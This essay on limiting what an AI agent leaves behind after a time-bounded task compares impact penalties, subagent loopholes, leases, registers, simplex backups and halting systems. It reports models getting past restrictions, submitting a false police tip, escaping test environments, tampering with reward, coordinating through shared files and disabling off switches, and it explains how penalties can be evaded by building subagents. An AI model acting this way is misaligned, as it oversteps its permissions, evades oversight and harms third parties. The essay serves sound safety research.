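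### The false tip and the October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) sorts what Claude models did on real websites into four categories. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

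Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives more detail on several cases. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a way to run commands on the university's server. While helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database "without paying the fee." It also used tokens from a local government's property map to send requests directly to the server behind the map.

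Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page did not describe the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18.

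The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. But they "did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The empty name fields fit the ban on personal data. So the model may well have followed all of these rules and still sent police a false statement about a murder.

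The run would have looked like a success, because the model had to produce an example task for the page and carry it out, and it did both. A check that the form had gone through would have passed. But the run left an entry in the police department's tip records, which Anthropic's test could not read.

Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after the model sent it, on September 28. The police say they first heard of it on October 7, although Anthropic says it shared the finding on October 8. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

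Nothing in the test limited the damage the tip could do. It did no harm because it landed among the spam, and officials have not explained why it went there. If a detective had read it, it could have wasted days of work or pointed to an innocent person.

The delay probably occurred because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It described this practice in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, and said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. Since the October report, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all of the described cases in testing.

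Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact," which seems fair on the known facts. The cases also included a second incident with forms, in which a model submitted them to another government website when it should have stopped first, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Carelessness or selection

The false tip looks like carelessness. Anthropic concluded that the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to reach a goal. Sending something false didn't get the model past any obstacle, and a harmless question on another page would have completed the task just as well.

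The case of the state agency's database is closer to the argument about passing plans. A fee kept the model from finishing its project, and it used the token to get around the fee. Anthropic puts most of the October cases in this group and calls the behavior "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The model doesn't have to compare thousands of plans to do this. It tries the permitted route, fails, and tries the next one. If a task has no permitted route to success, every successful run went around a restriction, so Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each cybersecurity challenge is solvable.

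*BABA-Bench* reports results that fit this account. Among the runs that reached every outcome, 11% broke a rule on light tasks, 24% on standard tasks and 45% on hard ones. This would be expected if hard tasks make the clean route fail more often than the shortcut. But carelessness could produce the same pattern. If each opportunity for a slip carries the same small risk, hard tasks would need only about five times as many opportunities as light ones to reach 45% (0.89⁵ is about 0.56), which is plausible for longer, more complicated work. Comparing the passing runs with failed runs of the same tasks would help to separate the two explanations. Careless slips should be at least as common in the failed runs, whereas shortcuts that help should be more common in the passing ones.

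Selection can also happen in training, before the agent has any plan to choose. Some practice tasks in reinforcement learning have flaws that let a model score without doing the work. For the August post, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

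This experiment is the strongest evidence here that rewarding a flawed check makes harmful shortcuts more likely, because it changed the training and compared the results. But it is an extreme case, since Anthropic chose only tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. During an earlier freeze, the company flagged just over 10% of its real training tasks for problems of any kind, including tasks that were merely broken.

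It is unclear whether telling an agent to behave or to clean up makes a difference. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access," because a false statement about the environment can lead a model to doubt that what it finds is real. The advice makes sense, but the company gives no measurement of its effect. In one experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript from the earlier incidents to include stronger signs that the environment was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. In some of the original incidents, though, the models had tried to stop the task, and they never tried to hide what they had done.

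The figures above do not show what share of passing runs leave something harmful behind, which is the number that matters most for a time-limited plan. Most test environments disappear soon after scoring, along with any leftovers. To measure the share, researchers would have to keep the machines on, list everything still running, scheduled, stored or promised, and judge which items could do harm. They could then repeat the same tasks, this time instructing the agents to clean up, and count the harmful items again.

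## Comparing the end state with a world where the AI did nothing

An end check covers only what somebody thought to list, so the obvious fix is to add the condition "and nothing else changed". A nightly script or an unlisted account would then count against a plan even if nobody had thought of it.

### The frame problem

Programmers have long needed to specify what must stay the same as well as what must change. Suppose the specification of a payroll program requires only that one nurse's salary be £40,000 after the program runs. A program that sets this salary correctly and erases all the others meets the specification. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the underlying difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969, in work on machines that reason about actions. Most things stay the same when somebody acts, and there are too many to list. Program specifications usually handle this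 with a frame condition, which names what the program may change and requires everything else to keep its old value.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, makes such conditions easy to prove for computer memory. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the program C runs, C uses only memory that P describes or that C itself allocates, and Q holds if C finishes. P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The frame rule is:

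from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The only condition is that C must not assign to a named variable that appears in R. If a program replaces a 3 in memory cell 1 with a 4, the proof needs to describe only cell 1. The rule then guarantees that a 7 in cell 2 is still a 7, and that every other cell is unchanged too. The rule is sound because a program that also wrote to cell 2 could not have a proof that describes only cell 1.

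This would help with part of the hospital move. If the specification lets the agent's software change only the record store, adding a line to the crontab violates the specification, because the crontab is a different file. This holds even if nobody thought of nightly scripts beforehand.

The proof works because the definition of a programming language covers everything an instruction can do, and because no other program is writing to the same memory. Neither condition holds outside the computer. Nobody has a complete account of what a phone call to a supplier can change. Patients arrive, staff resign and prices move, so "nothing else changed" would be false on day 30 even if the agent had never started. The job also causes changes nobody asked for. The hospital group cannot move its records without taking business away from the old supplier, which cuts staff as a result. A frame condition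 strict enough to rule out the staff cuts may also rule out the move.

One compromise is to specify which features of the world the agent may change and make it ask a supervisor about the rest. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call a proposal of this kind promising but not general, because it relies on such features. Their own method penalizes the agent for changes instead of forbidding them.

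### Choosing a baseline

At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. An agent making an omelette will accept the penalty for breaking eggs because it can't earn the reward otherwise. It will walk around a vase because knocking it over would save only a few steps.

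The choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose the old supplier has 40 staff on day 0, and four of them will retire by day 30 whatever happens. The agent cancels the contract on day 10, and the supplier dismisses six people on day 20, which leaves 30. If d simply counts the difference in staff, three common baselines give three different penalties:

| Baseline | World used for comparison at time t | Penalty |
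|---|---|---|
| Starting state, s₀ | The world before the agent acted | 40 − 30 = 10 on day 30 |
| Inaction, sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world now if the agent had never acted | 36 − 30 = 6 on day 30 |
| Stepwise inaction, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world now if the agent had skipped only its last action | 0 on every day |

The starting-state baseline counts the four retirements against the agent, which gives it a reason to stop people from retiring. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline and either of two ways of measuring differences, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

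The inaction baseline avoids this fault but can give the agent a reason to undo the good it has done. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to match the world where it did nothing, in which the vase breaks.

Stepwise inaction penalizes each effect once, when the agent causes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. But in the example it doesn't penalize the dismissals. On day 10, canceling the contract has not yet changed the number of staff. On day 20, the supplier will dismiss six people whether or not the agent acts that day.

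Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is the inaction rollout. After each action, the model runs forward twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, with the agent inactive in both. It then compares the two futures, and a value V counts as

(1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(state after k further steps)

where γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99 and one step per day, the six dismissals add 6 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 5.4, to the penalty on day 10. If the supplier waited a year to dismiss them, they would add only 0.15.

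Rollouts suit a time-limited plan because they assume the agent is off while everyone else carries on, which is what happens on day 31. They still depend on what doing nothing would lead to in the middle of a job. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The hospital's agent is in a similar position on day 15, when half the records are at each site. Abandoning the move then could do so much damage that almost any shortcut would look harmless by comparison.

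### Measuring the difference

Counting staff covers only staff. A more general method asks what the agent could still do from each state. Let reach(s, x) be 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't, with values in between if speed or chance matters. Relative reachability is the average loss over all N states:

d(s ; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max( reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

If a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and a plan makes three of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.3. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

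Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could achieve on it after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

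Suppose that doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 10 and 5, and an action changes them to 7 and 6. The sizes of the changes, 3 and 1, add up to 4, and dividing by 15 gives 0.27. With λ at 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty reduces the action's reward by 0.18.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down can achieve more by avoiding the shutdown, and a penalty only on losses would not discourage that. In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, even though none of the goals described those effects. However, a version that compared only one step ahead still disabled its own off switch. An agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next, so the unscaled penalty for disabling it immediately could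 be as low as 1. The penalty would have been 250 if the comparison had been with an actual shutdown.

Both measures consider the best the agent could do from a state, so they penalize some leftovers too little. One command removes the nightly script, so on day 30 the script hardly reduces what a capable agent could still reach. But nobody at the hospital group knows to run that command. A long enough rollout with the agent inactive corrects for this, because it includes day 45, when the script overwrites the doctor's allergy correction. If no other copy exists, no later action can bring the correction back.

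### An agent that builds another agent

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that these penalties limit what one particular agent can do, but that agent may be able to build another that they don't limit.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot A earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. A's one auxiliary goal is for a robot to reach a red button. That goal has value γⁿ when A is n moves from the red button. A starts eight moves away, so with γ = 0.99 the value is 0.92, and A is penalized whenever the value rises above this baseline. The quick route to the blue button passes close to the red one, where the value rises to 0.99. With a heavy penalty, A therefore takes a winding route that stays at least eight moves from the red button. This route takes 28 moves, so the reward is worth 0.99²⁸, or 0.75.

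A can also build a subagent from nearby parts. The subagent walks the quick route in nine moves while A stays where it is. Even when the subagent is one move from the red button, A is still eight moves away, so the penalty is zero. If building the subagent takes five moves, the reward is worth 0.99¹⁴, or 0.87. Building the subagent is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 moves.

The trick works only if A gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent took orders, A could tell it to step onto the red button, and the value of A's auxiliary goal would rise to 0.99. A therefore does better with a subagent that ignores its orders. This incentive is a problem for a plan with an end date, because A, the agent most likely to know about the subagent, could not stop it.

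*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* gives an extreme example in which a robot, A, walks along a corridor lined with squares that permanently give any robot the power to teleport anywhere. The penalty keeps A exactly two moves from the nearest square, so it zigzags past the squares. Then A builds a subagent that steps onto a square. If the penalty also covers losses of ability, the subagent can disable A but commit to carrying it to the red button in two turns whenever A asks. A never asks, so its measured power stays the same while the subagent can go anywhere.

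Stepwise inaction does even less to prevent this. Once the subagent exists, A does nothing, and the comparison is between doing nothing and doing nothing. The penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does, so only the building phase can cost anything. A can avoid that cost too by programming the subagent to stand still for its first two turns, which leaves A's own best route to the red button unchanged. Armstrong summarized when a subagent defeats a penalty:

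| What the penalty covers | With stepwise inaction | With the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a fixed list of variables | Yes | No |
| Loss of the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gain in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong worked out these examples by hand, and they do not show a trained agent discovering the strategy. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to satisfy many constraints at once. But a limited version of the problem does not require a clever agent. The hospital's agent could finish on day 30 with less access than it started with, while the support agent it hired has the access instead.

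One seemingly natural fix, adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty, first requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong asks what separates a programmed robot from a boulder that A has set rolling. Neither can change course, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask what either could do.

Turner accepted that this was a serious open problem and suggested using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal. An agent that builds a subagent to hold back its score on that goal would then hold back its real work. Armstrong replied with another schedule. If A finishes the subagent on time, the subagent holds A back for one turn and then pursues the goal. If A pauses for a turn, the subagent starts one turn late but doesn't hold A back. Both cases have the same value, so no step of the construction is penalized more than doing nothing. Turner largely agreed. Another critic objected that a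 penalty based only on the agent's own goal can't prevent side effects that don't affect that goal.

Later researchers have reused the basic comparison for other purposes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust λ as violations occur. Nayebi uses a penalty that depends on how likely certain facts are, and not on what the agent could achieve:

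(1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

Each uᵢ is a feature of the world scored from 0 to 1, such as whether the off switch works, and b and b′ are the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. If one action lowers the chance that the switch works from 0.99 to 0.79 and doesn't change three other features, the penalty is 0.05. Since the modeled state lists the active sub-agents, one feature could be that none is running. It would be better to make the comparison there, because the agent can't hide a running sub-agent by giving up control of it. But doing nothing leaves the world unchanged in Nayebi's basic model, so the model does not address how the world would have changed without the agent.

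### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

The one-in-10,000 cap in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis compares harm instead of change. Let ω stand for everything the world model leaves uncertain, and let W(π, ω) be the course of events when the controller is π. Written out, the cap is

P over ω ( someone comes to harm in W(AI, ω) but not in W(DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Both worlds share the same ω, so the comparison is person by person. Suppose that without the AI, a wrong record harms one patient in 2 of every 10,000 scenarios. With the AI, that patient is safe, but a different patient is harmed in 2 of every 10,000. The total risk is the same, yet the formula gives 0.0002, which is over the limit. The limit also applies to all patients combined, so if 100,000 patients in the hospital group share the risk equally, each can bear a risk of only about one in a billion.

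This has clear advantages over an impact penalty. The agent may make any change that harms nobody, and it gains nothing by keeping sushi from a customer. Damage by a subagent also counts the same as damage by the agent, because the formula covers what happens to people.

Whether this comparison catches leftovers depends on how far W runs and on what the hospital group is assumed to do if the AI does nothing. If the modeled events stop on day 30, the comparison misses the allergy correction lost on day 45. If the AI does nothing, the hospital group might keep the old system, or it might hire a human contractor who leaves the same script behind. With the contractor, the same patient is harmed in both worlds, so the script doesn't count against the AI.

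### Davidad's status quo penalty

Davidad's earlier plan penalizes an AI according to how far the world's path diverges from the status quo, the path it would take if no powerful AI system acted. Davidad recognized that this creates the incentive seen in the sushi test. An agent that loses points whenever the world departs from the forecast has a reason to control things unrelated to its task so that the forecast comes true.

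His answer is to make the model deeply uncertain about human behavior, allowing a range of possible decisions without giving them probabilities. The agent would have to limit the largest possible divergence. Suppose, for example, that a ward manager goes home sometime between 4 and 8 o'clock. If the status quo is a forecast of exactly 6, the agent can reduce the divergence to zero by arranging for the manager to leave at 6. Now suppose the model allows any time in that range, and the manager's unknown choice is the same in both worlds. If the agent arranges a 6 o'clock departure, the largest divergence is two hours, because the manager might otherwise have left at 4 or 8. It is zero if the agent leaves the manager alone.

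A commenter on the plan asked how davidad would define divergence, and how an agent under this penalty could get anything done when every useful action has knock-on effects. The objection is strong, since moving the records means calling the manager, and a call may delay the trip home by an unknown amount. If the model allows almost any human response, every useful plan could have a very large worst-case divergence, and the agent might do best by never starting. Davidad acknowledged that parts of the plan were still a research agenda, and he gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

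Another commenter suggested removing the incentive directly. Before calculating the score, the designers would set the irrelevant variables in the model to their status quo values, whatever the plan did to them. The agent would then gain nothing by changing those variables or holding them steady. But the designers must know which variables to treat this way, and the score would no longer reflect real damage to them. If the old supplier's staff were among those variables, a plan that put 30 people out of work would score the same as one that put no one out of work.

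### Comparing readings or comparing the modeled world

A comparison with doing nothing misses the same hidden state as the original check if it uses only the observables. Two endings with the same readings on day 30 are equally far from any fixed baseline, even if one contains a harmful script. In the earlier two-variable example, both variables stay at zero if the agent does nothing. At step 10, comparing the readings shows only the 0.002 in x1. Comparing the modeled state also shows the 5.2 in x2, and a rollout to step 30 shows 198.

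The comparison has to cover the modeled state, and the model has to run well past the planning horizon with the agent switched off. The model also has to include any other agents that the agent created, even those on other companies' machines. Even then, two worlds can match in everything the model contains and still develop differently. For example, two storage suppliers might quote £8 on day 30 whether or not the agent has started a rumor about prices. A model that predicts next month's quotes from this month's shows no difference between the two worlds. A model that includes what each supplier expects the other to do predicts quotes of £10 after the rumor.

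## Limiting what a plan may create

Measuring what a plan changed requires a model that runs well past day 30. Designers can also restrict the plan while it runs, so that it creates little that could outlast it. Davidad proposed a version of this in his earlier plan. He advised scoring the whole trajectory, including every action the AI takes, because a score based only on the final state lets the end justify any means.

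### Conditions on the whole run

For a terminal condition, the verifier evaluates one state, φ(s_T), where T is the horizon. For a trajectory condition, it evaluates everything up to T:

φ(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

Rules about an agent's actions are useful because nobody can read the complete state at the end of a plan, and an action is often much easier to observe than the trace it leaves. The hospital group can record the agent's two-minute call to a storage supplier, but no sensor reads the supplier's belief that its rival will raise prices, which may last for years. A rule that the agent may not discuss one supplier's prices with another would have caught the rumor on the day it started. If the complete state could be read, observing actions would add no information about later harm, because two runs that end in the same complete state have the same prospects from then on.

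A trajectory condition can also require cleanup. Whatever the agent creates on day t, it must delete on some day t′, with

t < t′ ≤ 30

Ray showed that a gate cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. Adding a deadline helps because the verifier can then detect a breach at a definite time, by matching creations to deletions in the log on day 30. But the verifier still cannot make the agent delete anything, so the script keeps running even after the plan fails the check.

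Trajectory conditions miss much of what other people and other agents do, such as the old supplier's staff cuts and the support agent's unlogged actions. A ban on editing the crontab may also just lead the search to a plan that uses an outside service, as the hospital group's first patch did. Some engineering devices avoid that weakness by making things end unless somebody decides to keep them.

### Leases

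Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for file servers that let other computers keep copies of a file. Before anyone changes the file, the server has to get approval from every computer with a copy, or some of them may go on using the old version. If one of those computers has crashed, the server could wait forever. Gray and Cheriton's server therefore grants each copy for a fixed term, and the holder has to renew it. If a computer doesn't respond, the server waits for the term to run out and then makes the change. A crash causes a delay but no errors, as long as the computers' clocks run at nearly the right speed.

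At the hospital, the scheduler would run the nightly script only while its lease was valid. Suppose each lease lasts seven days, and only a named member of staff can renew one after day 30. A lease the agent renews on day 30 runs out on day 37. If one clinic still uses the old system until day 44, the staff member renews the lease once, on day 37. The script then stops on day 44, so the doctor's allergy correction on day 45 is safe. If nobody knows about the script, it stops on day 37 and the clinic's late entries no longer arrive. That is a real problem, but the staff are likely to notice it.

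The rule about who may renew a lease matters as much as the lease's length. A script that can renew its own lease can run indefinitely, and so can a support agent that can persuade the help desk to renew its lease every week.

Leases help for the same reason that detectability does, which is that hidden state does less damage if it dies out on its own. When a lease expires, the script is removed whether or not anyone has found it, but what it has already done isn't undone. In the two-variable example, x2 was the number of damaged records in thousands, and it grew by a factor of 1.2 at each step. If the script that causes the damage loses its lease at step 15, x2 stops at 1.2¹⁴, or about 12.8. Without a lease, x2 would pass the harmful level of 100 at step 27, so a lease that lasted until then would expire too late. Someone therefore has to estimate how quickly a problem they can't see could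 become serious.

### Child tasks that cannot outlive their parent

Unix-like systems put related processes into a process group, and one command can send a signal to the whole group. A child process starts in its parent's group but can leave it, as programs designed to run in the background usually do. Linux control groups are stricter. Any process a member starts joins the same control group, an ordinary program doesn't have permission to leave, and an administrator can end everything inside at once.

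Structured concurrency builds a similar rule into programming languages. Martin Sústrik named it in 2016, and Kotlin and Swift now support it. A parent task starts its child tasks inside a block, which cannot finish until every child has finished. Cancelling the parent also cancels its children, and the block still waits while they clean up.

The hospital's existing terminal condition requires that the agent's process has exited. Under structured concurrency, the agent cannot exit while one of its children is running, so a forgotten copying job would keep the agent's process alive and the plan would fail on day 30. The hospital would catch a leftover job it used to miss, using the same four readings.

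The nightly script would still get through, because cron starts it and it isn't the agent's child. Neither a process group nor a block reaches a support agent on another company's machines, or the old supplier's staff who have agreed by email to wipe some disks on day 40. If a child hangs while writing to the record store, the rule also keeps the agent from finishing until somebody kills the child, which may leave a record half written.

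### A register for everything the agent creates

The hospital group could keep a register of every account, agent and purchase. It would be of little use if the agent had to remember to fill it in. A better design takes away the agent's own power to create these things and gives it to a gateway:

1. The agent asks the gateway for, say, a hosting account, and gives a purpose, an end date and instructions for closing it.
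2. The gateway creates the account and writes the entry in a single operation, so the account cannot exist without the entry.
3. If the account belongs to a sub-agent, the entry names the agent that created it.
4. On day 30, staff go through the list. They close each item or assign it to a person who will be responsible for it.

An action log would contain much of the same information, but somebody would have to work out what each action left behind. A register would list those things directly, including the unlisted account with prepaid credits and the 36-month hosting contract.

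A register is complete only if everything the agent creates goes through the gateway. Suppose the agent creates 40 things during the move and each has an independent 5% chance of getting around the gateway. The chance that at least one is missing from the register is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

One such route appeared in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the models also wrote files to an internal service that OpenAI used for fetching software components. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the files as a message board. A register of accounts, agents and purchases would probably not have recorded this, because writing a file to an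 existing service creates none of the three.

Purchases are easier to control, because the hospital group can refuse to pay for any order the gateway didn't issue. Many organizations already reject invoices that lack a purchase-order number. If the group tells its suppliers about this rule in advance, a supplier that accepts an informal promise from the agent takes most of the risk.

### Contracts that end by themselves

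A contract can have an end date and no automatic renewal, so that it ends if nobody acts, as a lease does. The date usually has to fall somewhat after the horizon, since the records still need hosting on day 31. Suppose the agent may sign only for day 30 plus three months. Under the supplier's prices, it would take the rolling contract at £5,500 a month instead of the fixed one at £4,000. The group would pay £4,500 extra over the three months, and its managers could decide for themselves whether to commit for 36 months. That seems a fair price, given that the fixed contract would cost £144,000 in total.

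A contract with an end date can still end harmfully. Lehman's Repo 105 transactions ended a few days into each new quarter, and the firm then had to find up to $50 billion. A useful rule therefore also has to require that nothing large is still owed when the contract ends. But some duties should continue after that. A company that hosts patients' records should keep the information confidential long afterward, and it should have to return or delete its copies, which takes time.

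### Keeping a way back open

Dalrymple's thesis includes a safeguard that approves an action only if a backup controller could still recover afterward. It resembles the black-box simplex architecture, a descendant of the computer scientist Lui Sha's idea of pairing a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. Engineers don't need to analyze the complex controller, which is why they call it a black box. At each step:

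1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A checking program predicts the states that the action could lead to.
3. From each of those states, it simulates the backup for a number of steps. The backup must avoid every unsafe state and reach a region where it can stay safely.
4. If the simulation succeeds, the action goes ahead and the program stores the backup's moves. If it fails, the system carries out the moves stored at the previous step.

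The plan starts with a known way back. Each step either finds a new way back or uses the stored one, so one is always available, even though the program looks only a few steps ahead. This makes long plans much easier to verify.

In the hospital move, half the records are still at the old site on day 10, so the backup plan is to return there. Canceling the old contract would remove that option, so the check would reject the cancellation. The agent would have to wait until the new site could run without the old one. By then, the supplier's staff cuts would matter much less to the hospital group, but they would matter just as much to the people who lost their jobs.

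This all assumes that the simulation starts from the true state. In the two-variable example, one unit of input at step 0 gives x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 at step 1. A backup that has both values can apply an input of −1.2, which returns x2 to exactly 0 and leaves x1 at −0.7, from where it decays. A backup that reads only x1 and assumes that x2 is 0 treats the disturbance as one that will fade on its own, so it does nothing, and x2 reaches 198 by step 30. The original action passes the simulation in both cases, but the result is justified only when the backup has the true value of x2.

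The last action is the hardest to check, because after the agent exits on day 30, the hospital's own staff have to be the backup. If the simulated staff can delete a script that the real staff have never heard of, the check will approve an exit that the real staff can't recover from.

### Bounding the harm of each action

A backup controller has to be good enough to recover. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that needs no backup controller. It rejects an action if the probability of harm might be too high, even when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

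The system gives each theory a probability based on the data so far and ranks the theories from most to least likely. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Suppose the agent wants to create the nightly script, and the limit is 5%:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
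|---|---|---|
| The clinics all switch on time | 0.6 | 1% |
| One clinic switches late | 0.3 | 4% |
| Staff correct records at the new site first | 0.1 | 30% |

With α = 0.2, the third theory would need a probability of 0.2 to stay, so it drops out. The bound is then 4%, and the guardrail allows the script. With α = 0.05, the third theory stays, the bound is 30%, and the guardrail rejects the script. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. If that prior is 0.5, the more cautious α = 0.05 gives a guarantee of just under 90%, compared with just under 60% for α = 0.2.

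But small risks add up. If every action had a 10% chance of causing harm, 25 actions would cause harm with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. In a simulated game of up to 25 moves, a guardrail with the 10% limit often failed even when Bengio and colleagues gave it the true theory. To keep the total risk under 1% over 3,000 actions, the average risk per action would have to be about three in a million. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that long-running models' persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

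Whether the bound covers leftovers depends on how people define harm. If an action is harmful only when the next state is bad, creating the script on day 5 is harmless. If harm includes everything that follows, the bound can account for what happens on day 45, provided one of the theories predicts it. Bengio and colleagues assume that somebody has specified harm and that the true theory is among those considered. They also leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate, a large gap when the agent searches for plans that pass.

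### Stopping the model within 35 seconds

AI companies have put much of their recent effort into stopping models quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, using a central system described in its *Control Room*.

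Control Room has some of the strengths of the devices above. It covers every research job that uses a model's output, so it works as a register with an off switch. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The halt is delayed because that infrastructure stores each job's permission for a short time before checking it again, much like a lease. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models stops.

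OpenAI had reason to want a faster shutdown. On September 20, an agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Cutting the time from alert to shutdown to 35 seconds is a large improvement.

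Even a 35-second delay in stopping agents can be long at the scale of current research. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each acted once every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 more actions in the 35 seconds after the order to stop.

The halt stops the model's output but does not undo the effects of earlier output. OpenAI could not take back the questions that had reached the outside chatbot, however quickly it stopped the run. At the hospital, a halt would leave every leftover in place except perhaps the support agent. That agent would stop only if its model ran on the same infrastructure. Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch is enough even to stop the model, since large models run in data centers around the world and a company may not control all of them.

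### How the devices compare

The ratings below assume that people set up each device competently and that the agent doesn't break it.

| Device | Running process | Created agent | Contract | Stored resource | Altered incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory condition | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Lease | Strong | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Process group or structured concurrency | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
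| Register with a gateway | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |
| Self-ending contract | None | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |
| Backup check (simplex) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Harm bound for each action | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Halting model output | None | Partial | None | None | None |

None of the eight devices is strong against created agents, because an agent running on another company's machines may have access, money and a model that the hospital group doesn't control. A lease on the agent's access to the hospital's records would still limit what it could do there. Leases work well for access keys but do nothing about patient data that somebody has already copied. The trajectory condition is the best device against altered incentives, because it can forbid the conversation that creates a belief.

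Combining devices helps when they miss different things. Structured concurrency misses the crontab line, but a scheduler that requires leases would catch it. A register could list the lease, and a self-ending contract could cover the outside service that might otherwise replace the script. For altered incentives, though, the other devices add little to the trajectory condition.

### What the limits cost

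Useful work often has to persist, so each limit needs a procedure for keeping things, and that procedure takes people's time. If the move leaves 60 leased items and each lease lasts a week, staff face eight or nine decisions a day. They may soon approve everything without looking, or write a program that renews every lease. Website security certificates are a similar case. Let's Encrypt, which issues them for free, chose a short life of 90 days partly to encourage website owners to automate renewal. This works well for certificates because each renewal checks that the owner still controls the site, but automatically renewing the lease on the nightly script would not check whether anyone still needed it.

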